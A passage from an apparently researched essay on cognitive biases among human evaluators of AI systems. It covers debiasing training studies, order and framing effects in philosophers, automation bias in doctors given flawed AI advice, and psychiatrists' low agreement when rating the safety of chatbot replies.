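| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

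These are large reductions for an hour of training, and much of the effect lasted two or three months. But neither method came close to removing bias. Immediately after the more successful game, participants' bias scores were still more than half their original level, and by the follow-up the game's effects on confirmation bias and projection had shrunk by about half.

Knowing about biases was a separate skill from avoiding them. People who had watched the first video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising and distinguishing biases in written examples. People who had played the game scored 59, but their own judgements improved more. A written exam for auditors on the names and definitions of biases could therefore reward knowledge of biases rather than the ability to avoid them.

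Some evidence also suggests that participants learned more than the answers to a few puzzles. The first game taught three types of confirmation-bias problem, and the test contained six. Straight after the game, players had improved both on the types they had practised (d = 0.78) and on those they had not (d = 0.79), although they did slightly better on the practised types once the researchers controlled for scores before training. Eight weeks later, the improvements were 0.24 and 0.65, and with the same control the difference between practised and unpractised types was no longer significant. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the improvement on problems that the game never taught. However, all six types were short questions in a test that participants knew was part of the study.

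The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from taking the same kind of test repeatedly. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviews experiments by Rhodes and colleagues in which people who had watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though less so than people who had played debiasing games. About a fifth of the Pittsburgh participants dropped out of the follow-up analysis. Korteling and colleagues dismiss the anchoring results because answers to the different anchoring questions were too weakly related to measure one tendency.

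### A business case that nobody announced as a test

Critics of debiasing, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, have argued that people may correct a bias when reminded to but still fall for it in ordinary life, where they get no reminders. Sellier and colleagues tried to answer this objection with graduate business students at HEC Paris. The school offered the students free training to improve their "managerial decision making ability", and the training consisted of the first detective game. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses. Different staff ran the training and the course, and nobody mentioned any link between them.

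In the case, which resembles the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student led a motor-racing team and had to choose whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing meant a sure loss, and racing looked attractive if the engine was likely to hold. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no clear pattern on its own. Another graph, with a different scale, showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that morning's cold. A student who already leaned towards racing might well stop after the first graph.

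Of the 182 students who had played the game before they saw the case, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played it. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, a relative reduction of 19%. The accepted manuscript gives the relative reduction as 29%, but the journal's current abstract, under the title *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gives 19%, which fits the percentages. The training therefore carried over to a new problem in a new setting, although most of the trained students still chose to race, which was the worse choice.

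Sellier and colleagues let students pick their own training session instead of assigning them to the two groups at random, so perhaps the better decision makers signed up early. The trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of the habit of checking one's first answer, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, before or after it. Half of those already trained chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those not yet trained. If early sign-up explained the result, the gap should have been narrower in this group, but it was wider. With so few people, though, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 54 percentage points.

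Whether the effect lasted is less clear. Among students who had trained no more than 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained 43 to 52 days before it. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these figures and concluded that the effect had not weakened. But the later figure comes from only 57 students and is only 9 points, or about 1.2 standard errors, below the untrained group's 72.2%. The data are therefore consistent with either an effect that lasted six weeks or one that had mostly faded by then.

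It is also unclear whether the training improved students' reasoning or made them more cautious in general. In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07 for untrained students), but they did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they made no more use of temperature, the one fact that should have decided the matter. They may have stopped piling up reasons for a choice they had already made, which would be an improvement in reasoning, but greater caution could produce the same pattern. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the effect, but confidence is a rough measure of caution. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The distinction matters a lot for auditors, because a course that made people reject more systems,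 safe and unsafe alike, would look like a success if researchers tested it only on unsafe ones.

### How much evidence there is

Korteling and colleagues searched for experiments that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or that measured transfer through behaviour in a different and realistic setting. Of 52 publications, 12 met their conditions. All 12 measured retention, for at most 12 weeks, and only the Paris study measured transfer. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, mostly aimed at the same six biases that interested the intelligence services. In most of these, games reduced bias and the effect lasted, and games usually did better than videos. The exceptions include an experiment in which a game left the bias blind spot unchanged, and another in which the advantage of games over a video had disappeared after 12 weeks.

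Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that such training helps people substantially in real life. They reach this conclusion partly because they misread the 19% as the share of students for whom training carried over, which they call low. Even with the figure read correctly, the only evidence for transfer is one experiment without random assignment. In an article for PsyPost, the researchers who ran it called for replications in other domains. Failed attempts may also have gone unpublished, as Korteling and colleagues point out.

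The review also suggests that the students may have learned only a "trick", to look for evidence against a hypothesis, while their general tendency to favour their own beliefs stayed the same. Even if that is true, an auditor who used the trick reliably would be useful, because a large part of an auditor's work is looking for evidence that a system is unsafe.

More recent work has not filled the gap. The scoping review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025) covers 16 articles about emergency care before patients reach hospital. Eleven propose ways to reduce bias, with feedback and follow-up among the most common, but only five of those eleven are primary research. The other six are discussion articles or reviews.

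### Order effects in professional philosophers

Philosophers are a good test of whether years of professional education protect people from judgement biases without any special course, because they train in logic and spend their careers judging difficult cases. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 similarly educated people from other fields.

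Participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which somebody can save five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life. In the "switch" version, the person diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one man. In the other versions, the person pushes or drops a man into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They rated the switch case 3.2 on average when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, although the order should not affect the rating. When the switch case came first, 24% of participants gave pushing and switching the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second.

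Philosophers were affected about as much as everyone else, in an experiment large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups. Professors who specialised in ethics did no better. The share of them who rated the two acts the same was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The difference between the ethics specialists and the other philosophers may be due to chance. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reported an earlier experiment that also found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups.

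Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between a programme certain to save some of the people at risk and a gamble that might save all or none of them. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the description gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% did when it gave the equivalent number who would die. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Most of the philosophers said they already knew about this kind of framing effect, but they were no less susceptible to it than the other philosophers.

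One objection is that the participants were not being irrational. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing would know that the numbers are exact. They add that if Mandel's reading explained the results, the wording should have had as much effect on whichever problem people read second as on the first, but it had less.

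The philosophers had not taken a course against order or framing effects, so the result doesn't show whether practice with feedback would have helped them. But it is evidence against the idea that people who reason well for a living will be less biased even without such training. In another experiment, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, professional philosophers were better than psychology students at suppressing irrelevant word associations, yet they were just as prone to the bias that this skill should have protected them from.

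### Why training may fail

One obstacle is that people do not notice the bias in themselves, and someone who thinks a warning applies mainly to other people has little reason to act on it. Researchers measure this bias blind spot by asking people how prone they and their peers are to various biases. One person may be right to claim less bias than others, but the members of a group cannot all be less biased than their peers. In the Paris study, students rated themselves less biased than their peers by an average of 1.26 points if they had not yet trained and 0.85 points if they had, so training reduced the blind spot but did not remove it. The game's personal feedback may have helped, because it is difficult to regard confirmation bias as other people's problem after seeing a list of one's own biased decisions.

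People who accept a warning about a bias still have to recognise when it applies. Morewedge and colleagues mention studies in which physicians, like patients, preferred different treatments depending on whether they read survival rates or death rates. The physicians presumably knew that 90% survival means 10% mortality, but nothing prompted them to convert one to the other. The same difficulty may explain why participants did not object to repeated backgrounds after the warning in Müller and Klausing's video.

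Feedback is also scarce outside the laboratory. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, are good at estimating the chance of rain, but research that Morewedge and colleagues cite found them overconfident about general knowledge. Auditors of AI systems get less feedback than forecasters. If they approve a system with a rare fault, it may run for years before anyone discovers the mistake, and if they reject a safe system, they will probably never learn that it was safe. They could still get feedback by practising on systems with planted or documented faults.

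Korteling and colleagues suspect that many biases arise because the brain works as a network of associations, which new information alters in ways that can't easily be erased. A rater who decides to ignore a misleading number may still be influenced by it. If they are right, keeping the number from the rater would be easier than removing its influence afterwards.

### Changing the procedure

An organisation can reduce judgement biases without training anybody. It can withhold information that has no bearing on the criterion, replace an overall impression with a fixed checklist, or collect each evaluator's rating before the evaluators talk to one another. It can also present the same information more clearly, as in a 2008 experiment by Larrick and Soll that Morewedge and colleagues describe. Replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons per 100 miles,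 while going from 34 to 50 saves about 0.9, yet people tend to think the second change saves more. In the experiment, people were better at recognising the larger saving when they saw fuel use in gallons per 100 miles. An audit report could similarly state how many people out of 1,000 a detector misses, since the difference between 99.0% and 99.5% detection looks trivial but halves the number missed from 10 to 5.

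Some changes of procedure do not reduce bias. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told a random half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent almost twice as long on the same biasing material, but the order and framing effects were just as large.

Varying the order would probably have done more. If every member of a panel reads the push case first, every rating of the switch case shifts upwards, and a larger panel will not correct it. If half of the panel reads the cases in each order, the average rating of the switch case is about 3.7, and two such panels should agree with each other. Individual members are as biased as before, but the bias now differs between them, so averaging can reduce its effect. The average is still half a point above the 3.2 that people give when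 they have read nothing else. Removing that difference would require each evaluator to judge only one case, which would take twice as many evaluators.

Researchers routinely withhold information that could bias the people who code their data. Sellier and colleagues had two people sort the students' arguments into those for and against racing, without telling them which students had trained or what the study was meant to show. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of the two coders was 0.93 for arguments in favour of racing and 0.90 for arguments against it. It is unclear from the study how much withholding this information helped, but coders can hardly favour a group if they don't know which students belong to it.

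The person detector for trains could be evaluated with similar precautions, but someone would first have to decide which information is irrelevant. Müller considers showing the images of a sequence in random order, since the AI component she describes would process each image separately. Raters would then not know that the blue patch behind a bush is a person who was in plain view a moment earlier. She expects this to make ratings milder and doubts that this is desirable when safety is at stake. Withholding the wrong information could therefore hide an important failure.

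A checklist would more directly keep danger out of a rating of person detection. Evaluators could mark each person in each image as found or missed, and a computer could calculate the share found. Evaluators wouldn't give an overall score, so they couldn't lower it because somebody was lying on the tracks. If the railway also wanted to know about danger, a separate column could record where each person was. But every evaluator who uses the checklist will overlook whatever its author forgot to include.

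Having evaluators rate independently before any discussion stops one confident colleague from swaying the others and preserves disagreements that can reveal an unclear instruction. It does not help when all the evaluators start with the same bias, as the philosophers did.

### Müller's claim and the rating of AI systems

Müller's claim is correct as worded, because immunity would mean that training removes a bias, and neither the Pittsburgh experiments nor the Paris study came near that. But her claim is not a reason to leave auditors untrained. A single session reduced measured bias by a fifth to a half, some of the reduction lasted for two or three months, and in one study the training improved a decision that was not presented as a test. Her own experiments are weak evidence on whether to train auditors, because they used a short video about the task, which is very different from an hour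 of practice with personal feedback. However, nobody in these debiasing studies was a professional auditor or had to evaluate an AI system, so it is unknown how much such training would improve an audit.

Several of the biases have close parallels in AI evaluation. An evaluator who has read the developer's accuracy figure before starting may anchor on it. Someone who rates chatbot replies one after another may be influenced by the previous reply when judging a mediocre one, as the philosophers were with the trolley cases. Confirmation bias could lead an auditor to stop after the first reassuring test if they expect the system to pass. Projection resembles the assumption that a detector sees as people do, which may be why Müller's participants forgave the detector for missing people who were hard to see. If the resemblance holds, a video would be a poor remedy, because its effect on projection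 had almost disappeared after twelve weeks (d = 0.14), while the game's effect was still moderate.

For most of the biases in these experiments, logic or statistics provides a right answer, so a trainer can tell people which way they err and by how much. But a trainer can't give the railway raters this kind of feedback on the weight they gave to danger until the organisation responsible has decided how much danger should count.

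## Experienced and AI-trained doctors given wrong AI advice

Doctors who work with AI see its advice next to a scan or case notes and have to decide whether to accept it. This task is closer to evaluating an AI system than the puzzles and business cases in the debiasing experiments are. Doctors also range from students to specialists with decades of practice, so researchers can compare people with different amounts of experience on the same cases. Several groups have used them to study automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

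The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research and is older than current AI. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of people working with automated aids and found that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice and omission errors when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey also discussed complacency, which means checking a machine too little, usually because other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias and complacency both occurred in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which leaves open whether training reduces it.

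### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

The most direct test of AI training is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

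Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. A random half got unmodified recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the recommendations. The errors were subtle but clinically significant. Trained doctors should have been able to identify them, according to the trial's registration (Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*). The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little that newer models have replaced ChatGPT-4o.

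The main outcome in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) was a diagnostic reasoning score that the researchers had defined in advance. Physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each one, choosing the best diagnosis, and proposing sensible next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

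| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained wrong advice. If the whole loss came from those three, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the later published version of the trial, adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The averages therefore include people who never looked at the wrong advice, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

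Some of the 28-point difference may not be automation bias, though, because the comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, which presumably helped. Suppose physicians would score 75 on these cases without advice, 85 with correct advice, and 57 with wrong advice. Then 10 of the 28 points would come from the benefit of correct advice and 18 from the harm of wrong advice. A third group given no advice would have made it possible to measure the two effects separately.

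The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that a bias remained after 20 hours of training but not how much the training had removed. The course halved the effect if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points over the six cases instead of 14, but made no difference if they would also have lost 14. It could even have increased the effect by making physicians more comfortable with the tool.

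To measure the effect of the course, researchers would need to give correct or flawed advice to both trained and untrained physicians and compare the losses from flawed advice. This would take many participants. The confidence interval around the 14-point loss implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. Adding two untrained groups of the same size would bring the trial to 88 physicians and give the difference between the two losses a standard error of about 4.1 points (2.9 × √2). The course would have to reduce the loss by about 8 points for its effect to be distinguishable from chance, so the trial could easily miss a 5-point reduction.

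Other studies of AI training also lack an untrained comparison group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) tested the effect of access to an LLM on 60 physicians, all of whom had been trained. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI before working on cases with a chatbot. They still did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence by the chatbot, but this was a pilot of a teaching exercise, and students without the lecture might have done worse.

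### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

Professional experience is easier to study than training because researchers can recruit people who already differ in it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

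| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors per 100 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5 |

In 100 cases with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists would make about 26 more errors than very experienced ones (80.2 − 54.5 = 25.7), but only 5 more than moderately experienced ones. Most of the benefit of experience therefore appeared only in the very experienced group. Even they got more than half of these cases wrong, though they did about as well as the other radiologists when the suggestions were correct.

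The benefit of experience in ordinary work depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 5 of every 100 suggestions are wrong, the same percentages give a difference of about 1.3 errors per 100 cases (5 × 0.257). This assumes that people follow wrong advice equally often however rare it is, but they may well follow it more often when it is rare, because they have had less reason to doubt the system.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is a machine's advice. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram so, as in the Pakistani trial, we don't know how many of the 12 cases they would have misread by themselves. The correct suggestions probably raised their accuracy on the other cases. The difference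 between 79.7% and 19.8% is therefore an upper estimate of the harm from wrong advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) filled both gaps. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial product that marks suspected aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. Three were residents with at most a year of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. The two readings were at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless.

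Without the software, the residents rated the harmless spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With the software's marks, this fell to 7 of 30. The middle group went from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the neuroradiologists stayed at 19. The residents' recommendations for a follow-up scan also rose from 9 to 21, while the neuroradiologists' fell from 8 to 6.

On this evidence, long experience protected readers completely, whereas in the mammography experiment it protected them only partly. With only three readers per group, one unusually sceptical neuroradiologist could account for much of the result. The tasks also differed. A reader can zoom in on a marked spot and see that it is a loop in a blood vessel, but the boundary between two BI-RADS categories is less definite, so a suggestion can more easily sway the reader's judgement.

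The software also helped the residents. Working alone, they found 69% of the real aneurysms (25 of 36 chances, with three readers and 12 aneurysms), and with the software they found all of them. A course that taught residents to distrust the software would have to prevent the unnecessary follow-ups without losing these 11 extra detections.

### When the AI misses something

The aneurysm study tested false alarms, which lead to commission errors. Many of its readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch everything and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed. Dratsch and colleagues likewise reported that inexperienced radiologists followed the AI more than their seniors did when it suggested too high a category. Much of the evidence that experience protects people therefore concerns an AI that raises too many alarms, whereas misses are usually the more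 dangerous fault in a safety evaluation.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers judged mammograms first without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In 14 of the 60 cases, the AI had failed to mark a cancer. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of these cancers they found, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something in a healthy breast. Readers correctly cleared more of these cases with the tool (39%) than without it (21%).

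The readers may have dismissed the AI's false alarms and trusted it when it marked nothing. However, they all read without AI first, and marking fewer suspicious areas in the second round for any reason would produce the same two changes. Eye tracking only weakly supports the first explanation. When the AI had missed the cancer, readers fixated on points in the image 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are statistically significant but seem too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points. Perhaps the readers looked at the cancer almost as carefully as before but took the missing mark as a reason not to worry about it.

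### Warnings next to the advice

In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America, Thomas Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The Pakistani group has since tested something close to the first suggestion in a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026).

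The set-up was similar to the first trial's. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. This time both groups got the same flawed advice, but one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

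Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest sign in these studies that something other than long experience can protect people from wrong AI advice. But the interval is wide, so the benefit could be anywhere from too small to matter much to as large as the whole loss measured in the first trial.

The warnings' effect on the physicians is also debatable. A general reminder that the model is fallible encourages physicians to think harder, but a red light on a particular case gives them new information about where the error is. They may have examined the flagged cases more carefully, or they may have trusted the light instead of the recommendation and so still deferred to a machine. Cases with a green light on wrong advice would help distinguish these explanations, because physicians who merely obeyed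 the light would do worse on them than physicians who saw no light. The reminder and the light also appeared together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

The traffic light is only useful if the models that control it make different mistakes from the one giving the advice. One of these three models was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the adviser. People planted the errors in the trial, and a model may recognise these more easily than errors it would make itself. The benefit could therefore be smaller in practice.

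### From using advice to judging a system

The researchers scored the diagnoses that doctors reached with an AI's advice. Nobody in these studies had to judge whether the AI itself was safe enough to use, as an auditor must, so the results apply to auditors only where the two jobs overlap.

They overlap most when the auditor sees the system's answer before working out the right one. Suppose a system misreads 10 of 100 scans, and an auditor who has seen its readings accepts five of the misreadings. The audit will then put the system's accuracy at 95% instead of 90%. A second auditor who sees the same readings may accept the same five, so agreement between the two wouldn't show that the audit is accurate. The mammography results suggest that a domain expert would accept fewer misreadings than a novice but would still accept some.

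An evaluator who uses an AI assistant is in almost the same position as the doctors. If a model labels chatbot replies as safe or unsafe and a person confirms the labels, the person can accept a wrong flag on a safe reply (a commission error) or miss a dangerous reply that the model passed (an omission error). Chen's results are a reason to check a sample of the passed replies, because a human reader is most likely to relax when reading them.

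The size of the effect probably does not carry over to auditors. Dratsch and Kim both began with a run of correct AI outputs to build trust, and the doctors' goal was to diagnose the patient. Auditors are assigned to find faults, which should make them more suspicious, and they can test a system on cases with known answers before they look at its output. They may also make the opposite error and rate a system lower for disagreeing with them, as Müller's participants did when rating explanations.

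Doctors sometimes follow an AI's advice for reasons other than believing it. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, found that when residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI risk estimate, they still changed the treatment plan to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. People who act on an audit may face similar pressure, so it would be sensible to record what evaluators think of an output separately from what they recommend doing about it.

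The studies also provide little evidence about AI specialists. A physician who has taken a 20-hour course is still a domain expert with some knowledge of AI. People who build such models might recognise the models' typical errors more readily, or they might trust the models more.

One precaution is to have auditors record their own answer before they see the system's. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the software's marks first, so their study does not show how well this would work, but it gives an idea of the extra time needed. Readers took 179 seconds per scan without the software and 136 with it, so reading 1,000 scans unaided would take about 12 hours longer.

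## Psychiatrists rating the safety of chatbot replies

No test can show that a chatbot replied unsafely to someone who says they are hearing voices, in the way a biopsy can show that a scan was misread. Developers often ask clinicians to rate the safety of such replies, and treat the average rating as the right answer when they train or test a model. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree closely enough to justify using the average this way.

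### The ratings

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, built around ten risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or encouraging avoidance in anxious people. The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, which produced 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists rated all of them without knowing which model had written each one.

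After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists scored each reply on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a written description of every level. Two factors concerned harm and the other six concerned quality. One of the quality factors, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", covered how clearly the reply communicates the limits of a language model and recommends professional help when needed.

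The table gives the single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC), Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
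| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every factor has an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the ICC to only 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening.

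The disagreement about boundaries was systematic. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Their average ratings differ by 1.69 points on a scale whose lowest and highest ratings are four points apart.

A constant difference in strictness between psychiatrists is enough to make alpha negative. If A and B gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although nobody had preferred a reply that a colleague disliked. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. The ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero, which suggests that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in weakly similar orders, so C seems to have applied a stricter standard than A and B rather than an opposite one.

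The low ICCs for harm have a different cause, at least in part. C's average for likelihood of harm was 4.78, so C must have given at least 78% of the replies a 5, because every other score is at least a full point lower. A low ICC is expected when scores vary so little between replies. The "poor" reliability does not mean that one psychiatrist regularly called a reply deadly and another called it harmless.

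To compare topics, Jafari and colleagues calculated the average distance between each reply's three scores and their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The deviation averaged 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, though the deviation for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, with a confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256. The extreme cases are more worrying than the averages, because the six most disputed replies in the set all concerned suicide or self-harm.

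### Three outlooks on one reply

The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and did not mark it down much for missing a chance to help. Psychiatrist B considered whether the user would go on to seek help, and objected to safe replies that were so cold that the person would close the chat. Psychiatrist C considered how people's circumstances, access to care and isolation differ. Since a chatbot lacks this information, C wanted it to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

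In one of the study's messages, a man says that he is drinking more, his hangovers are affecting his work and his wife wants him to cut back. Suppose a chatbot praises him for raising the subject, suggests that he write down every drink for a week and choose two days without alcohol, and tells him to see a doctor before stopping suddenly if he drinks every day. It never mentions that it is an AI. This reply and the scores below are hypothetical, but the scores are based on the interviews and the psychiatrists' average ratings.

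| Factor | A: safety first | B: keeping the person engaged | C: cultural context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm (5 = none foreseeable) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Empathy and validation | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Rater A notes that the reply warns the man about the one real danger, sudden withdrawal, and sends him to a doctor. Rater B likes the practical steps but finds the tone a little generic and thinks the man might not come back. Rater C notices that the chatbot assumes he can get to a doctor and hasn't asked what drinking means in his family or community. The reply loses two points on boundaries because the reminder is missing.

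Jafari and colleagues interpret high harm scores as more harm, so they write that C, who gave a 5, considered the replies more harmful than the other two psychiatrists did. However, their written scale defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, and the psychiatrists saw these descriptions on screen while rating. If the psychiatrists followed the scale, C considered the replies less harmful than the other two did but still found them inadequate, which is a coherent position.

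### What an average of the three means

The three psychiatrists' average score for boundaries in this example is 3.33. The nearest level on the scale, 3, describes a reply that has a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive. None of the psychiatrists thinks this description fits the reply, which contains no disclaimer.

The average also doesn't show whether the experts disagreed. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 average 3, and so do scores of 3, 3 and 3. A model trained on the averages will treat the two replies as equally good, even though one expert considers the first reply terrible and another considers it excellent. The average can also differ from the middle expert's score, as when scores of 1, 4 and 5 average 3.33.

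The choice of psychiatrists can then decide whether a reply passes. Suppose a reply needs an average boundaries score of at least 3 to pass. The constructed reply would pass with two psychiatrists like A and one like C (4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.33) but fail with one like A and two like C (4, 2 and 2, an average of 2.67). A larger panel would have the same problem, because its average would depend on how many psychiatrists of each kind the organisation happened to recruit.

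Averaging the ratings can still be legitimate, since an organisation may decide that each outlook deserves an equal say. Jafari and colleagues object that developers usually make this choice without noticing. They suggest asking experts to describe their outlook before they start rating, keeping the ratings separate, and sending the most disputed replies for further review.

### Whether more calibration would help

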